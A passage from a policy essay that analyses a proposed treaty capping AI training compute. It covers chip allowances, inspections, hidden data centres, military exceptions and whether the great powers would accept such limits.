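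10^25 / (9.89 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 320

H100s do about twice as many operations a second in a less precise format, so a cautious treaty would allow 160. The treaty would also need a limit for each run, because a state could otherwise use its whole allowance on one model. If training efficiency triples every year, the allowance would have to fall by two-thirds a year to stay equally strict. Countries without an allowance would resent the arrangement, much as many resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

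Inspectors from the rival power would prevent the most cheating, but they would also learn more than any other inspectors. They don't always have to enter a site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them. Monitoring the gates of a data centre would reveal new deliveries of chips, but not what the existing chips were training.

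A notification without detail reveals little secret information, but this also makes it weak evidence. A state could make its notices more useful in a later dispute by depositing a hash of its code and data with the technical body.

Expiry is the only remedy here that gets stronger over time. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that disable them unless several governments keep approving their use, though their draft doesn't require such locks. If the locks were fitted only at the exempted site, they could enforce an expiry date without anyone having to raid a military base. A hostile rival would probably refuse every extension, so a state should plan on having the exception for only one term.

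The best approach is probably to allow no exception for training above the cap, and to require slow network cables and light inspections at military data centres that only run models. If that made agreement impossible, the next best option would be to give each country a small allowance at one declared site, with a limit on chips and an expiry date. A self-judging clause, which lets each state decide for itself when the exception applies, would be worse than either, because states would limit their own training without a binding commitment from others to do the same.

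### Whether great powers would accept any of this

The case against all five remedies is that no great power will accept treaty limits on what it thinks it must do to survive. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A leader who believes this will not give up a secret programme to comply with a treaty, and will expect rivals to keep theirs.

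The United States has resisted outside review of its national-security claims before. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national-security grounds. The United States also kept its steel tariffs after World Trade Organization panels rejected its national-security defence of them in 2022. A country that rejects outside review of its security claims about steel seems unlikely to accept it for AI.

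Verification could also miss small data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would reach the training cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. If a state obeyed the treaty, its security would therefore depend on no rival having built such a site.

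One reply is that great powers have given up weapons without keeping a military exception. The United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons ban, and the first two destroyed the large stockpiles they had declared. This precedent is only moderately reassuring, since countries with nuclear weapons had little need for nerve gas. A country can also join a ban and secretly violate it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

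A better reply is that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, a secret programme endangers the country that runs it as much as its rivals. National security then becomes a reason for the ban. But this argument will persuade leaders only if they believe in the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

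Verification also does not have to be perfect. The hidden site with 1,000 chips could do about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so it would need eight years to reach 10^26, the size at which New York's law begins to apply. That would give other countries time to discover it. But this margin depends on limiting research as well as chips. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a one-year run starting two years from now could match a 10^26 FLOP run using today's methods.

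Inspections also have some political support. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That is closer to counting chips and checking cables, the measures negotiators would have the best chance of agreeing on for military sites, and falls well short of letting Chinese officials read American military code.
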